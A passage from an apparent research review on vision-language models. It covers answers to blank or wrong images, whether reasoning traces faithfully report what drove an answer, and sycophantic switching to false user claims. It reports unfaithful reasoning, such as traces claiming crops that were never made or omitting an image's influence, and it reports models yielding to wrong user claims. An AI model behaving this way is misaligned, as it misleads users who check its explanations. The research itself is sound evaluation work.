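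The large drops in score after cleaning, especially on MicroVQA, don't measure the share of the original score that was fake, because some of the deletions are due to chance. If three models guessed independently among four options, all three would be wrong on only $0.75^3$, or 42%, of the questions. B-Clean would therefore delete 58% of a test even if no model could answer any of it without the images. With five options, as in the two medical and biological tests, it would delete 49%.

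Chance can also lower the scores on the questions that remain. Suppose GPT-5.1 can answer a share $s$ of MMMU-Pro by looking at the picture and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy with images is then

$$s + \frac{1 - s}{4} = 0.76$$

which makes $s$ equal to 0.68. Suppose too that when it has to guess, it makes the same guess with and without the image. B-Clean would delete all its lucky guesses, and its score would drop from 76% to 68% without any change in how well it sees. The observed score was 67.1%.

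The same calculation for the other tests uses five options. By this calculation, repeated lucky guesses account for about 9 of the 24 points that GPT-5.1 lost on MedXpertQA-MM and about 10 of the 46 points it lost on MicroVQA. The calculation also predicts a fall of about 11 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro on MMMU-Pro, which didn't happen, so repeated lucky guesses can't fully explain the results.

A second effect is that the deleted questions were easier. From the figures above, GPT-5.1 with images correctly answered about 75% of the MicroVQA questions that B-Clean removed and 15.4% of those it kept. A question with strong hints in its text is likely to be easier for everyone, including a biologist who looks carefully at the image. B-Clean also tends to keep questions with a wrong answer key, because a sensible guess won't match the key. GPT-5.1's 15.4% is below the 20% expected from random guessing,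 which suggests that the remaining questions are unusually awkward.

To separate these effects, an evaluator could have people who can see the images rate each question's difficulty, then compare deleted and retained questions of similar difficulty. Running the blind test several times with the options shuffled would remove much of the luck. Asadi and colleagues say that scores on a cleaned test are useful only for comparing the models used to clean it, and they don't claim that models never use images. The blind scores of 32% to 50% are better evidence than the falls in score, because they are well above chance on tests meant to measure vision, and MMMU-Pro's designers had already filtered out questions that text-only models could solve.

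### Missing, blank and wrong images

A black image and a missing image are quite different inputs to a model, though researchers sometimes treat them as interchangeable, and many experiments replace the image with a black rectangle instead of removing it. If an upload fails, the model receives no image tokens, and the only clue that there should be a picture is that the user mentions one. If the user photographs the inside of a pocket, the encoder processes the black picture like any other and passes on a full set of tokens, which give the model positive evidence that there is nothing to read.

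A model could therefore pass one test and fail the other. For example, it might have learned to report that a picture is black but not to check whether a picture arrived. Developers need to run both tests because deployed assistants sometimes receive a black picture or no picture at all.

A wrong image is even harder to detect. Suppose the user asks whether her ibuprofen has expired and attaches a sharp photograph of a packet of paracetamol. The photograph itself looks fine, so the assistant has to compare it with the question to notice the mistake. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a training method that eliminated invented answers to blank images. Most of the remaining invented answers were responses to wrong images of the right general type.

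### A black image in three steps

If an assistant gives a date for a black photograph, it may not have noticed that the image is black, or it may have noticed and answered anyway. *To See or To Please* (Hong and Quan, 2026) separates these cases. Hong and Quan gave nine open models 1,000 questions each, including spatial questions, counting questions, questions that need outside knowledge, and yes-or-no questions from POPE. For each question, they compared how the model behaved when given the real image and when given a black one of the same size.

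Their first test is whether the model registers that the image is blank. They take a fixed set of statements such as "The image is completely black" and measure how much more probable each one becomes when the black image replaces the real one:

$$\text{LAD} = \max_{a} \left[ S(a \mid I_{\text{black}}, Q) - S(a \mid I_{\text{real}}, Q) \right]$$

Here $a$ is one of the statements, $Q$ is the question, and $S$ is the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to the statement. LAD stands for latent anomaly detection. A model passes if the value exceeds 1.5, which means that at least one statement has become about 4.5 times as probable per token.

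The second test is whether the black image changes the answer that the model would give. The visual necessity score measures the distance between two sets of next-token probabilities:

$$\text{VNS} = \sum_{w} P(w \mid I_{\text{real}}, Q) \, \ln \frac{P(w \mid I_{\text{real}}, Q)}{P(w \mid I_{\text{black}}, Q)}$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and Hong and Quan average the result over the 30% of positions in the response where it is largest. For the expiry date, the model might assign the digit 3 a probability of 98% when given a sharp photograph, leaving 2% for the other nine digits, but assign every digit 10% when given a black image. The score at that position would be about 2.2. If the model assigned the same probabilities with both images, the score would be zero. The pass mark is 1.0.

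The last test is what the model actually writes in response to the black image. A language model acting as judge decides whether the response commits to an answer or refuses. The three tests together sort each pair of a model and a question into one of four classes:

| Class | Registers the blank image? | Output changes? | Response | Share of 9,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual blindness | No | – | – | 5.6% |
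| Language shortcut | Yes | No | – | 18.6% |
| Visual sycophancy | Yes | Yes | Answers anyway | 28.1% |
| Robust refusal | Yes | Yes | Refuses | 47.8% |

"Visual sycophancy" is a misleading name for the third class. No user pressed the model to say anything, and Hong and Quan say they don't mean that the model seeks approval.

Earlier versions of the paper gave a much bleaker picture, with 75.9% of pairs in that class and no refusals at all. They had used a competition score for the last test:

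$$\text{CS} = S(R \mid I_{\text{black}}, Q) - S(a_{\text{best}} \mid I_{\text{black}}, Q)$$

$R$ is the model's own response and $a_{\text{best}}$ is the statement about blankness that gained most in the first test. A positive score was supposed to show that an invented answer was more probable than a refusal. But a model nearly always assigns a higher probability to its own wording than to a fixed sentence written by somebody else, even when its own wording is a refusal. The score was positive in 6,827 of the 6,828 pairs that reached this step, and in 4,299 of those the response was a refusal. The corrected version checks the response itself and withdraws the claim that refusal had disappeared.

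The boundary between the second and third classes still depends heavily on the pass mark chosen for the visual necessity score. Raising the mark from 0.5 to 2.0 increases the share of language shortcuts from 7.0% to 47.7%. A simpler measure, which needs no pass mark, is how often a model answered at all when given a black image. The average over the nine models is about 47%.

The models varied widely around that average. Molmo2-4B answered 99.4% of the time and Qwen3-VL-32B 1.1%. The two Qwen3-VL models fell into the robust refusal class in 93% and 98% of pairs. Molmo2-4B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B had about the same accuracy on real images (71.3% and 72.1%), but Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered from a black image less than half as often, a difference a buyer couldn't have seen from accuracy alone. Still, across the nine models, the more accurate ones tended to refuse more often (a rank correlation of 0.63),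 which gives some support to the idea that better training improves both.

Hong and Quan also conclude that larger models of the same generation invent answers more often. The third class grew from 25.5% to 40.1% between the 7-billion- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, and from 34.3% to 48.0% between the 11-billion and 90-billion versions of Llama 3.2 Vision.

Only the Llama family gives convincing evidence that scale makes this problem worse, because its overall rate of answering from a black image also rose with size, from 45.8% to 76.4%. For Qwen2.5-VL, the overall rate fell from 45.8% to 40.4%, and the third class grew mainly because fewer pairs counted as language shortcuts. When the researchers replaced the black image with random visual noise, the smaller Qwen2.5-VL answered 67.9% of the time and the larger one 9.4%. In Qwen3-VL, the larger model was better on both.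 The researchers also ran the two largest models in a compressed 4-bit form and the smaller ones at full precision, so size wasn't the only difference.

The change between generations is much bigger. When given a black image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 45.8% of the time and Qwen3-VL-8B 4.7%. Hong and Quan suspect that the later stages of training caused the drop, though their data can't rule out other changes between the models.

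A model that refuses to answer when the image is black may still answer when the image is wrong. The researchers also paired each question with an unrelated photograph that contained none of the objects in the question. Qwen3-VL-32B reported such objects 14.3% of the time. LLaVA-NeXT-7B reported them 37.8% of the time, although it had answered for only 14.2% of black images.

### When a good photograph is there

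None of these tests shows whether a model uses a good photograph when it has one. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. A probe is a simple classifier used to predict some property of a response from the numbers passing through the model's layers.

Nobody can directly observe whether a response ignored the image, so the researchers labelled responses by what the model said when the image was removed. A response was "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if it said it couldn't see an image. To keep the probe from learning only the topics of the questions, the researchers reworded each question four times and trained the probe on pairs where the same image and nearly the same question had received opposite labels.

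On VQA-RAD, the probes assigned the right label 75% of the time for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier that saw only the response text reached 62% and 59%. On MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA, the probes' lead over the text classifier varied more, from about 1 to 12 points. A probe that used the difference between the runs with and without the image reached 97% in one case, but this result is less impressive because the researchers had derived the labels by comparing the same two runs.

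Ben-Levi and colleagues think that mirages have two causes. In one, which they call textual bias, the question contains enough hints to answer it. In the other, the text is too thin for that and the model forms something like a false image. To estimate how much the text helps, they compare the probability of the correct answer $a^*$ given the question $Q$ with its probability given only "What is the answer?", written $Q_\emptyset$:

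$$\text{PHI} = \log p(a^* \mid Q) - \log p(a^* \mid Q_\emptyset)$$

For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so the text made the right answer about 3.3 times as probable. On VQA-RAD the average was −0.41, so the text made the right answer less probable, but the model produced mirages there too. If the two causes are real, deleting questions with revealing text would address only one of them.

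They present this as a hypothesis, and its weak point is how the method labels responses. An assistant might say "in date" without the photograph because most packets are in date, and "in date" with it because it read the date correctly. Because the two responses match, the method would label the second one mirage-like even though the assistant had used the photograph. Telling a guess from a correct reading requires a photograph that contradicts the expectation.

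### Expectation, counting and the step after seeing

The adversarial version of POPE does a mild form of this by asking about objects that usually appear with the ones in the photograph. Hong and Quan ran 200 questions from each version on the same nine models. Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 91.5% on randomly chosen objects to 81.5% on expected ones. Its "yes" answers rose by the same ten points, so the added errors were mostly reports of expected objects that weren't there. This model almost never answered when given a black image, while both Qwen2.5-VL models, which did so more than 40% of the time, lost only one point.

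The blank-image test and the adversarial questions evidently measure different weaknesses. A black image is so unusual that a model can learn to recognise it as a special case, whereas an ordinary photograph with one expected thing missing has no such obvious cue. An evaluator could make the test harder by altering familiar objects, for example by editing a dog to have five legs and asking how many legs it has, which a model would get right only by counting.

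Counting is difficult for these models even in unaltered photographs. The nine models averaged 63.0% accuracy on "how many" questions and 80.1% on the yes-or-no questions from POPE. Part of the gap arises because yes-or-no questions are easier to guess correctly. Some of the errors are probably perception errors, which removing the image can't diagnose.

A model can also read a picture correctly and then fail to use what it read. In *Compose and Fuse*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) built small logic puzzles from facts such as "Bob is curious" and rules such as "Curious people are purple". The rules were always in text, while the facts appeared as text or as simple diagrams, with some irrelevant facts mixed in. Four open models with 5.6 to 8 billion parameters averaged 94.5% accuracy with the facts in text and 65.3% with the facts in diagrams, compared with 25% for guessing.

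This is close to the comparison Goyal proposed for measuring how much performance a model loses when it has to get information from an image. The loss here is 29 points. Goyal would expect the narrow link between image and language model to be the cause. But the models reliably recognised the facts in the diagrams when that was their only task, and most of the loss disappeared when they wrote down the facts before reasoning about them. Wang and colleagues, who ran these tests, conclude that the models have difficulty combining what they see with what they have to work out.

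The puzzles are artificial and the models are small, so the loss may be a different size in a current commercial assistant. But the remedy is easy to try. For the medicine packet, the app would first prompt for the date on the label, and only then for whether that date has passed.

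## Does the written reasoning report what the model saw?

When an assistant writes down the date on a packet before comparing it with today's, the user can check that date against the packet. Reasoning traces contain many sentences that can be checked this way. But they can look convincing even when they explain an image that nobody supplied, as Asadi and colleagues found.

### True, causal and complete

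Suppose the assistant writes, "The packet is marked EXP 03 2026. It is now May 2026, so the medicine has expired." Every statement is true. But if the assistant would also have called a packet marked 2028 expired, its answer didn't depend on the date, and the trace is a false account of how it reached that answer.

A trace can also contain a false statement and still correctly show how the model got its answer. For example, the assistant might misread 03 as 08 in an expiry date and conclude from the misread date that the medicine is still good.

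Finally, a trace can leave out something that affected the answer. For example, the last digit of the month may be blurred, and the assistant may settle on 3 only because the user mentioned finding the packet at the back of a cupboard. The trace gives the date on the packet as 03 2026, which is correct and did lead to the answer. But the user thinks the assistant read the whole date from the image, when it partly guessed the month from her remark.

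A trace is faithful if it reports every step that contributed to the answer, even if the model misread the image in one of them. Many researchers instead use "visual faithfulness" to mean that the trace's statements about the image are true. A paper can therefore report a gain in visual faithfulness without testing whether the traces report the steps that produced the answers.

A model does billions of calculations for each word, so no trace could list everything that went into an answer. A workable standard is that the trace should include any factor that, if different, would have changed the answer.

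### Checking the statements against the image

Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, measured whether the statements are true. They used a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, as a judge. The judge first described the image, then split the trace into steps and labelled each one as perception (a claim about the image) or reasoning (a conclusion from earlier claims). It then decided whether the image supported each perception step. The unfaithful perception rate is

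$$\text{UPR} = \frac{\text{number of perception steps that the image does not support}}{\text{number of perception steps}}$$

They tested four models with seven billion parameters, all of which other developers had made by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason. The rate for one of them, ThinkLite-VL, was 13.4% on the perception questions of a test called MMEvalPro and 22.0% on HallusionBench, which includes visual illusions. All four models took MMVP, a set of 300 questions about visual details:

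| Model | Unsupported perception steps (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MM-Eureka | 6.9 | 30.7 |
| Ocean-R1 | 8.2 | 41.3 |
| ThinkLite-VL | 8.4 | 35.0 |
| OpenVLThinker | 11.8 | 50.7 |

Of the four models, the most accurate made the most false statements, and the least accurate made the fewest. Four models are too few to establish a rule, but a buyer who chose among them by accuracy would have gotten the least truthful traces. Uppaal and colleagues also show cases in which a false description precedes a correct answer, and one in which the model draws the wrong conclusion from a true description.

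To check the judge, two of the researchers annotated 300 traces by hand. The traces averaged 5.7 steps, of which a little over three were claims about the image and 0.6 were false. One trace had eight false steps. The judge's counts of claims about the image had a correlation of 0.93 with the human counts, but the correlation for false steps was only 0.69 overall and 0.56 on science questions.

These correlations compare error counts for whole traces, so the judge and a person could each find one error in a trace, but in different sentences. A gap as small as the one between Ocean-R1 and ThinkLite-VL therefore means little. The method also can't show which true statements the model used.

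### Changing a step to see whether the answer changes

Finding out whether a reasoning step caused the answer requires an experiment. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) ran one in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, using DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two models that can zoom in while they reason. The questions came from $V^*$ Bench, which covers small objects in large photographs, and HR-Bench, which has 4K and 8K images.

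In one condition, GPT-4o rewrote the trace to contain a single mistake, such as the wrong colour for a cart, that favoured one of the wrong options. In the other, the researchers kept the text but replaced each zoomed-in crop with one from a different part of the photograph. The two regions could share no more than about a tenth of their combined area. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

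| Model | Test | Mistake in the text | Wrong crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | $V^*$ Bench | −13.1 | −1.1 |
| | HR-Bench 4K | −13.3 | −0.8 |
| | HR-Bench 8K | −9.0 | +0.1 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | $V^*$ Bench | −8.2 | −1.6 |
| | HR-Bench 4K | −4.5 | −0.1 |
| | HR-Bench 8K | −3.2 | −0.6 |

All the drops from mistakes in the text were statistically significant, but chance could easily explain all the changes from wrong crops. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignore the visual evidence in their traces.

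That conclusion needs some qualification because the full photograph stayed in the model's input throughout, so the model could still have found the cart there. The researchers also held the text fixed. If a trace already said "the cart is green", the model could have answered from that sentence, even if it had originally learned the colour from the crop.

The two changes also differ in strength, because the altered text supports a particular wrong answer, while a misplaced crop usually shows something irrelevant. A fairer test in the medicine example would replace the close-up of the date with a close-up of a packet marked 03 2028 and delete any sentence that states the date.

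The text also has a smaller effect than the contrast in the table suggests. DeepEyes started at 89.0% on $V^*$ Bench and still answered about three-quarters of the questions correctly with a mistake in its own reasoning. This is good for accuracy, and the model may have corrected for the false step by looking at the photograph again, but it also means that the written steps often didn't decide the answer.

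### Whether the model zoomed in on the right thing

An app could show users the region that the assistant zoomed in on as evidence for its answer, but this only helps if the region contains what they asked about. Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) checked this on $V^*$ Bench in *CodeV* by giving GPT-4o the question and the crops. They counted a model's zooming as faithful if at least one crop showed an object mentioned in the question.

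Among correct answers, DeepEyes met this standard 57% of the time and Pixel-Reasoner 43%. Hou and colleagues suggest that the models often guess the answer from clues in the text, such as the answer options. But the models also had the full photograph and could have seen the object there. Removing the photograph would separate these two explanations, which neither this check nor the swapped crops can do.

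Liu and colleagues set a stricter standard. They asked GPT-4o whether the crops supported the whole answer, and separately had it answer the question from the crops alone. On $V^*$ Bench, GPT-4o answered correctly from 59% of DeepEyes's sets of crops and 41% of Pixel-Reasoner's, although the models got 89% and 87% of the questions right. Human annotators put the shares at 56% and 44%, so GPT-4o's limitations don't explain the gap.

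Much of the shortfall comes from questions about two objects' relative positions. DeepEyes's crops supported its answer in 76% of questions about a single object's attributes but only 10% of questions about positions. A crop of the cart alone would meet Hou and colleagues' criterion, but it can't show whether the cart is left of the dog. DeepEyes still answered 87% of the position questions correctly, presumably by using the full photograph for at least some of them.

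A misplaced crop doesn't prove that the model answered without using the image, but it is poor evidence for the user. She can't confirm a date from an enlarged picture of blank cardboard, though she can see that the crop is blank.

A model's written reasoning can also describe zooming in when the model never did. Thyme, another model with access to image tools, used them in fewer than 10% of its attempts, and Hou and colleagues found that it often reasoned as though it had cropped an image when it hadn't. A developer can catch this without a judge by checking the surrounding software's record of every function call.

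Both groups blame the rewards used in training, which encourage a model to use its tools without checking what they return, so a useless crop earns as much as a good one. Hou and colleagues trained their own model, CodeV, with an added reward for crops that help to answer the question:

$$R = \lambda_{\text{acc}}\, r_{\text{acc}} + \lambda_{\text{tool}}\, r_{\text{tool}}$$

Here $r_{\text{acc}}$ scores the answer, $r_{\text{tool}}$ is the average score of the tool's outputs, and the $\lambda$ weights give the answer more importance. CodeV's rate of faithful zooming was about 1.3 to 2 times that of the other models that regularly used tools.

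Liu and colleagues rewarded crops from which a judge could answer the question. With this reward alone, the model learned to make very large crops, sometimes of the entire image, so they added a bonus for small ones. The share of sufficient crops on $V^*$ Bench rose to 76%. Swapping in a wrong crop now lowered the score by 3.7 points, a statistically significant drop, although the effects on HR-Bench as a whole were not significant.

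Better crops didn't reliably improve accuracy. Among questions where each model zoomed in, Liu and colleagues' model beat Pixel-Reasoner on $V^*$ Bench (91.1% against 87.4%) but did worse on HR-Bench 4K (72.4% against 76.1%). This supports the view that evaluators should measure evidence quality separately from accuracy. Since the gain in accuracy is uncertain, the main argument for accurate crops is that people can check them.

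### What the trace leaves out, and what it wrongly credits

To detect an omission, a researcher needs to know of an influence that the trace should mention. Tartaglini, Wu and colleagues (2026) found an unusual one in *A Heart Means Recursion*. They asked models to write a simple program that lists the contents of a tree-shaped data structure in order. Such a program can use recursion, where a function calls itself, or iteration, which uses a loop. They also included a picture of a coloured shape and told the models to look at it.

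GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 always wrote iterative solutions when given no picture and recursive ones when shown a red heart. The researchers tried 288 combinations of shape and colour, with 20 solutions for each, and counted a symbol as steering the model if it changed the share of recursive solutions by at least 10 percentage points. They then sorted the reasoning traces into those that gave the symbol a role, those that dismissed it and those that never mentioned it. Claude Opus 4.7 returned no traces.

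| Model | Did the symbol steer it? | Credited (%) | Dismissed (%) | Not mentioned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 50.4 | 16.9 | 32.7 |
| | No | 74.7 | 15.7 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 25.0 | 71.5 | 3.5 |
| | No | 19.3 | 77.9 | 2.8 |

GPT-5.4's traces credited the symbol in 2,111 of the 2,826 cases where the model's behaviour hadn't changed, and in only 140 of the 278 where it had. So only 6% of the traces that credited the symbol came from cases where the behaviour had changed.

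However, the 74.7% figure doesn't show that all those traces were false. GPT-5.4 never used recursion without a picture, so a symbol that pushed it towards iteration couldn't produce a measurable change. In one trace, the model interprets a pink X as forbidding recursion and chooses iteration. The X may have contributed to this choice, even though the model would have made the same one without it. The instructions probably encouraged such explanations too, since another trace mentions that the prompt emphasises choosing a strategy based on the image.

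Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly made the opposite mistake, dismissing symbols that seemed to affect its output. Without a picture, it used recursion 40% of the time. At that rate, the result of 20 attempts would often shift by 10 percentage points by chance alone. Some symbols counted as affecting its output may therefore have had no effect, in which case the traces dismissed them correctly.

The sorting was also rough because it relied on keyword rules, which put a trace that merely described the shape in the "dismissed" column. The traces came from the companies' interfaces, which may return summaries of what the model wrote.

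There is stronger evidence that traces omit a picture's influence. When Tartaglini and colleagues inserted a picture without mentioning it in the instructions, some symbols still raised GPT-5.4's use of recursion by up to 50 points, yet none of its traces mentioned the picture. As a control, they also tried ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, which produced no systematic shift towards recursion in GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the tasks were unrelated to what the pictures showed, so we don't yet know whether, for example, a reassuring logo on a packet could change how a model reads a blurred digit. If it did, these results give little reason to expect the logo's influence to appear in the trace.

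### Whether longer reasoning makes a model look away

A common explanation for false statements in traces is that a model gives less attention to the image the longer it reasons. The claim goes back to *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, May 2025), which compared eight reasoning models with the ordinary Qwen2.5-VL models they were built on. The reasoning models hallucinated more on five perception tests. They also gave less attention to the image tokens, and less still when their traces were longer.

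Attention has a precise meaning here. When a layer of the model updates the vector for token $i$, it draws on the earlier tokens in proportion to weights that add up to one:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

The attention layer computes the vectors $q$, $k$ and $v$ from the tokens, and $d$ is the dimension of $q$ and $k$. A model has many sets of attention weights, and researchers usually report the share that goes to the image tokens.

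The image's share of attention tends to fall as the text grows, simply because attention is divided among more tokens. If a photograph takes up 280 tokens and every token gets equal weight, the image receives 70% of the attention when there are 120 text tokens, but only 20% when there are 1,120.

A low share also doesn't mean that the image has stopped influencing the answer. Once the model has read the date from the image and written "03 2026", later steps can get the date from those words. The share doesn't include the vectors $v$ either, so a token with a small weight can contribute a lot if its vector is large.

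Attention measurements can show where a layer could have taken information from directly, and they can suggest which steps to examine more closely. To show that a step depends on the image, a researcher has to change the image, or block access to it at that step, and see whether the text changes.

Dilution doesn't explain why attention to the user's instruction rose in Liu and colleagues' longer traces, since the instruction hadn't become any longer. But they lengthened those traces by adding a vector to the model's internal states at every layer, and the vector may have affected attention in ways unrelated to length.

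In their tests, accuracy typically rose and then fell as the reasoning got longer, for both perception and mathematics. Leaving the reasoning section empty also lowered accuracy, so shorter reasoning was not always better. The best length was usually shorter for perception than for mathematics.

Trace length also explains little of the difference between models. On Liu and colleagues' perception questions, MM-Eureka wrote longer traces than Ocean-R1 (an average of 140 tokens versus 90) and was about as accurate. In Uppaal and colleagues' test, MM-Eureka made slightly fewer false statements than Ocean-R1.

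*Seeing Through the Chain* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured attention on 300 photographs and confirmed that two reasoning models give the image a much smaller share of their attention than the ordinary model does. The study compared different models, so it doesn't show how the same model's attention changes when it reasons for longer.

Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* that ordinary vision-language models also pay less attention to the image as they write, so declining attention is unlikely to be a cause specific to reasoning models. The team instead studied where false statements occur in the reasoning trace, mainly using one model, R1-Onevision-7B.

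GPT-5 labelled each segment of the traces as normal or "divergent" (making associations instead of describing the picture), and three graduate students checked the labels. The hallucination rate was about five times as high in the divergent segments. Part of this difference may follow from the definition, because a segment that speculates beyond the picture is more likely to mention something that isn't there. Still, the finding suggests that the content of the extra text matters more than its length. For example, a model is unlikely to do much harm by reading the date twice, but it might by speculating about how long people usually keep medicines.

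All these experiments used small open models, mostly built on Qwen2.5-VL. Several of these models got worse at perception after being trained to reason, but the experiments don't establish that falling attention was the reason or that current commercial assistants have the same problem.

### What a clean trace says about the answer

Fang and colleagues found a more encouraging result for people who want to rely on traces. They asked models to describe photographs and used CHAIR, which counts described objects that aren't in the picture, on the reasoning and the final answer separately. The answer almost never contained invented objects when the reasoning had none. When the reasoning did contain them, most answers did too, though a fair number didn't. Ma and colleagues found a correlation above 0.96 between hallucination rates in the reasoning and in the answer.

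These results seem to conflict with Uppaal and colleagues' finding that true statements and correct answers often occur without each other. The tasks explain much of the difference. When the task is to describe a photograph, the reasoning is close to a first draft of the answer, so both tend to list the same objects. On a multiple-choice question, a model can describe the picture wrongly and still pick the right option. CHAIR also counts only invented objects, so if an assistant read the date correctly but got the comparison wrong, CHAIR would record no error in either the reasoning or the answer.

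Fang and colleagues call their comparison causal, but they only sorted traces that the models had produced on their own. A blurred or cluttered photograph could cause errors in the reasoning and in the answer independently. The team later trained models on corrected reasoning, and hallucinations fell, but the training also favoured correct answers, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning.

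The correlation justifies using a trace as a screening test. If a developer can reliably check the statements in a trace against the photograph, a trace with no errors is a good sign that the description contains no invented objects, at least for similar models and tasks. Rejecting every answer with a flawed trace would discard some good answers. A trace that merely reads well is not evidence that the description is accurate, because the correlation is with statements that someone has checked.

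The correlation of 0.96 doesn't justify assuming that correcting the trace would correct the answer. The planted mistakes are more direct evidence, and they lowered the accuracy of DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner by between 3 and 13 points, far less than the correlation might suggest. But those models were choosing between options, and a false step may do more damage when a model is writing a description. To find out, a researcher could correct one false sentence in a trace, leave the photograph and the preceding text unchanged, and let the model continue from there.

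## Does the assistant keep to the image when the words are false?

Researchers planted mistakes in DeepEyes's reasoning, which misled it on some questions even though it still had the photograph. False words can also come from outside the model, such as from the user, a caption or reasoning supplied with the picture, text printed in the picture, or a question that assumes something untrue. The test for sycophancy, which compares the model's answers with and without the false words, works for all four.

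Users are often right, which complicates the scoring. The person holding the medicine packet can probably read the date better than a model working from a shrunken photograph. If the photograph is blurred and she says the last digit is a 3, the assistant has good reason to rely on her word. It is sycophantic only if it gives up a date that the photograph clearly shows. If every user statement in a test is false, researchers can't distinguish an assistant that keeps to the image from one that ignores its user.

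### When the user gives a wrong answer

*Have the Vision-Language Models Lost Confidence?* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2024) introduced MM-SY, the first benchmark for sycophancy in vision-language models. It has 1,500 simple questions about photographs, 150 for each of ten tasks such as naming a colour, counting and judging position. The model picks one of four options. If it picks the right one, the user asks it to switch to a particular wrong one, in a suggestive, polite or forceful tone. The sycophancy rate is the share of cases in which the model switches.

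LLaVA-1.5, a small open model, switched 94.6% of the time. GPT-4V switched about 31% of the time for the two milder tones and 57% for the forceful one, while Google's Gemini switched about 50% and 79% of the time, respectively. Asking up to five times raised the rates by less than five percentage points on the three models the team tested this way.

All these models are now old. The design also mixes claims with instructions. A request to choose another option is both, so a model could comply without treating the claim as true.

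Rahman, Anwar and colleagues (2025), in *PENDULUM*, put a hint in the question instead. They wrote roughly 2,000 questions on 751 images, including many difficult ones such as camouflaged animals, confusing perspectives, puzzles and unusual lettering. Each model answered every question without a hint, with a correct hint and with a wrong one.

The wrong hint turned a correct answer into an incorrect one on 5% of all questions for GPT-5, 8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 17% for Qwen-VL-Max and 23% for Janus-Pro-7B. Janus-Pro-7B got only about half the questions right without hints, so it lost nearly half of its correct answers, compared with about 7% for GPT-5. The GPT-5 figure may be unreliable, because in the published accuracy table GPT-5 has the same scores with wrong hints as without hints in all six image categories, which looks like a copying error.

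Hints mattered most where the picture was hard to interpret. On the puzzles, Qwen-VL-Max scored 43% without a hint, 100% with a correct hint and 3% with a wrong one, so it was mostly repeating whatever the user had suggested. On images of lettering, it scored 79%, 82% and 77% in the same three conditions. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a similar contrast.

That is encouraging for the medicine packet, since an expiry date is printed text. But some of the wrong hints about text were easy to dismiss. In one published example, the word in the picture is "create" and the hint is a jumble of letters. Misreading a date as "August" is much more plausible.

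### A plain statement misleads most

Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, tested five reasoning models in August 2026 on 462 questions about clock faces, pathology slides, mathematical figures and photographs that invite racial stereotypes. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly when no answer was suggested. They then gave the model a wrong answer in five ways: as a plain statement, as the user's belief, with strong conviction, with a claim to authority, and as something other people agree on.

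In the single-turn version, the false claim came with the question. In the multi-turn version, the user raised it after the model had answered, and the model could still see its earlier reasoning. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the final answer changed to the user's wrong one. The first column gives each model's accuracy without pressure.

| Model | Accuracy | Plain statement | Conviction | Average of five, single-turn | Average of five, multi-turn |
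|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 66.8 | 30.8 | 9.7 | 17.0 | 23.6 |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 65.1 | 52.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 | 10.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.9 | 60.4 | 14.4 | 40.1 | 51.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.9 | 78.9 | 17.9 | 43.4 | 44.0 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 46.3 | 66.8 | 53.3 | 59.6 | 54.5 |

Averaged over the models, a false statement in the question misled the model 58% of the time when stated plainly, 45% when backed by a claim to authority and only 24% when expressed with strong conviction. So "the date is August 2026" would mislead a model more often than "I'm absolutely certain that the date is August 2026". One possible reason is that the plain version reads like a fact supplied with the question, whereas the emphatic version sounds like an opinion that may be in dispute.

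Islam and colleagues reworded each kind of pressure three times to check that the result didn't depend on one wording. Plain statements still ranked first and authority second, but the order of the weaker kinds was less certain.

Rates were highest on the pathology slides. Three AI judges also assessed whether the reasoning traces for these questions conceded ground to the user. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share that did rose from 76% in the single-turn version to 96% in the multi-turn one. The researchers suggest that a model can more easily reason its way out of its initial reading of an image when the question requires fine visual judgement.

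Guessing is another likely cause. The pathology questions have yes-or-no answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 94 of the 150 right. Suppose it knew the answer to a share $s$ of them and tossed a coin for the rest:

$$s + \frac{1 - s}{2} = \frac{94}{150}$$

This gives $s \approx 0.25$, so about 60% of its correct answers would be lucky guesses. For GPT-5.4 Mini, which got 83 right, the share would be about 80%. A model that drops a lucky guess when the user disagrees hasn't abandoned any visual evidence. The clock-face sample has a different weakness. No model read more than 17 of the 62 faces correctly, and Mistral Small 4 read only one.

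The same reasoning applies to the table, where more accurate models gave in less often in the single-turn version, without exception. This seems to support the case for better training, but a more accurate model also has fewer lucky guesses among its correct answers, so part of the difference may come from how the researchers selected the questions.

### Whether the reasoning gives way first

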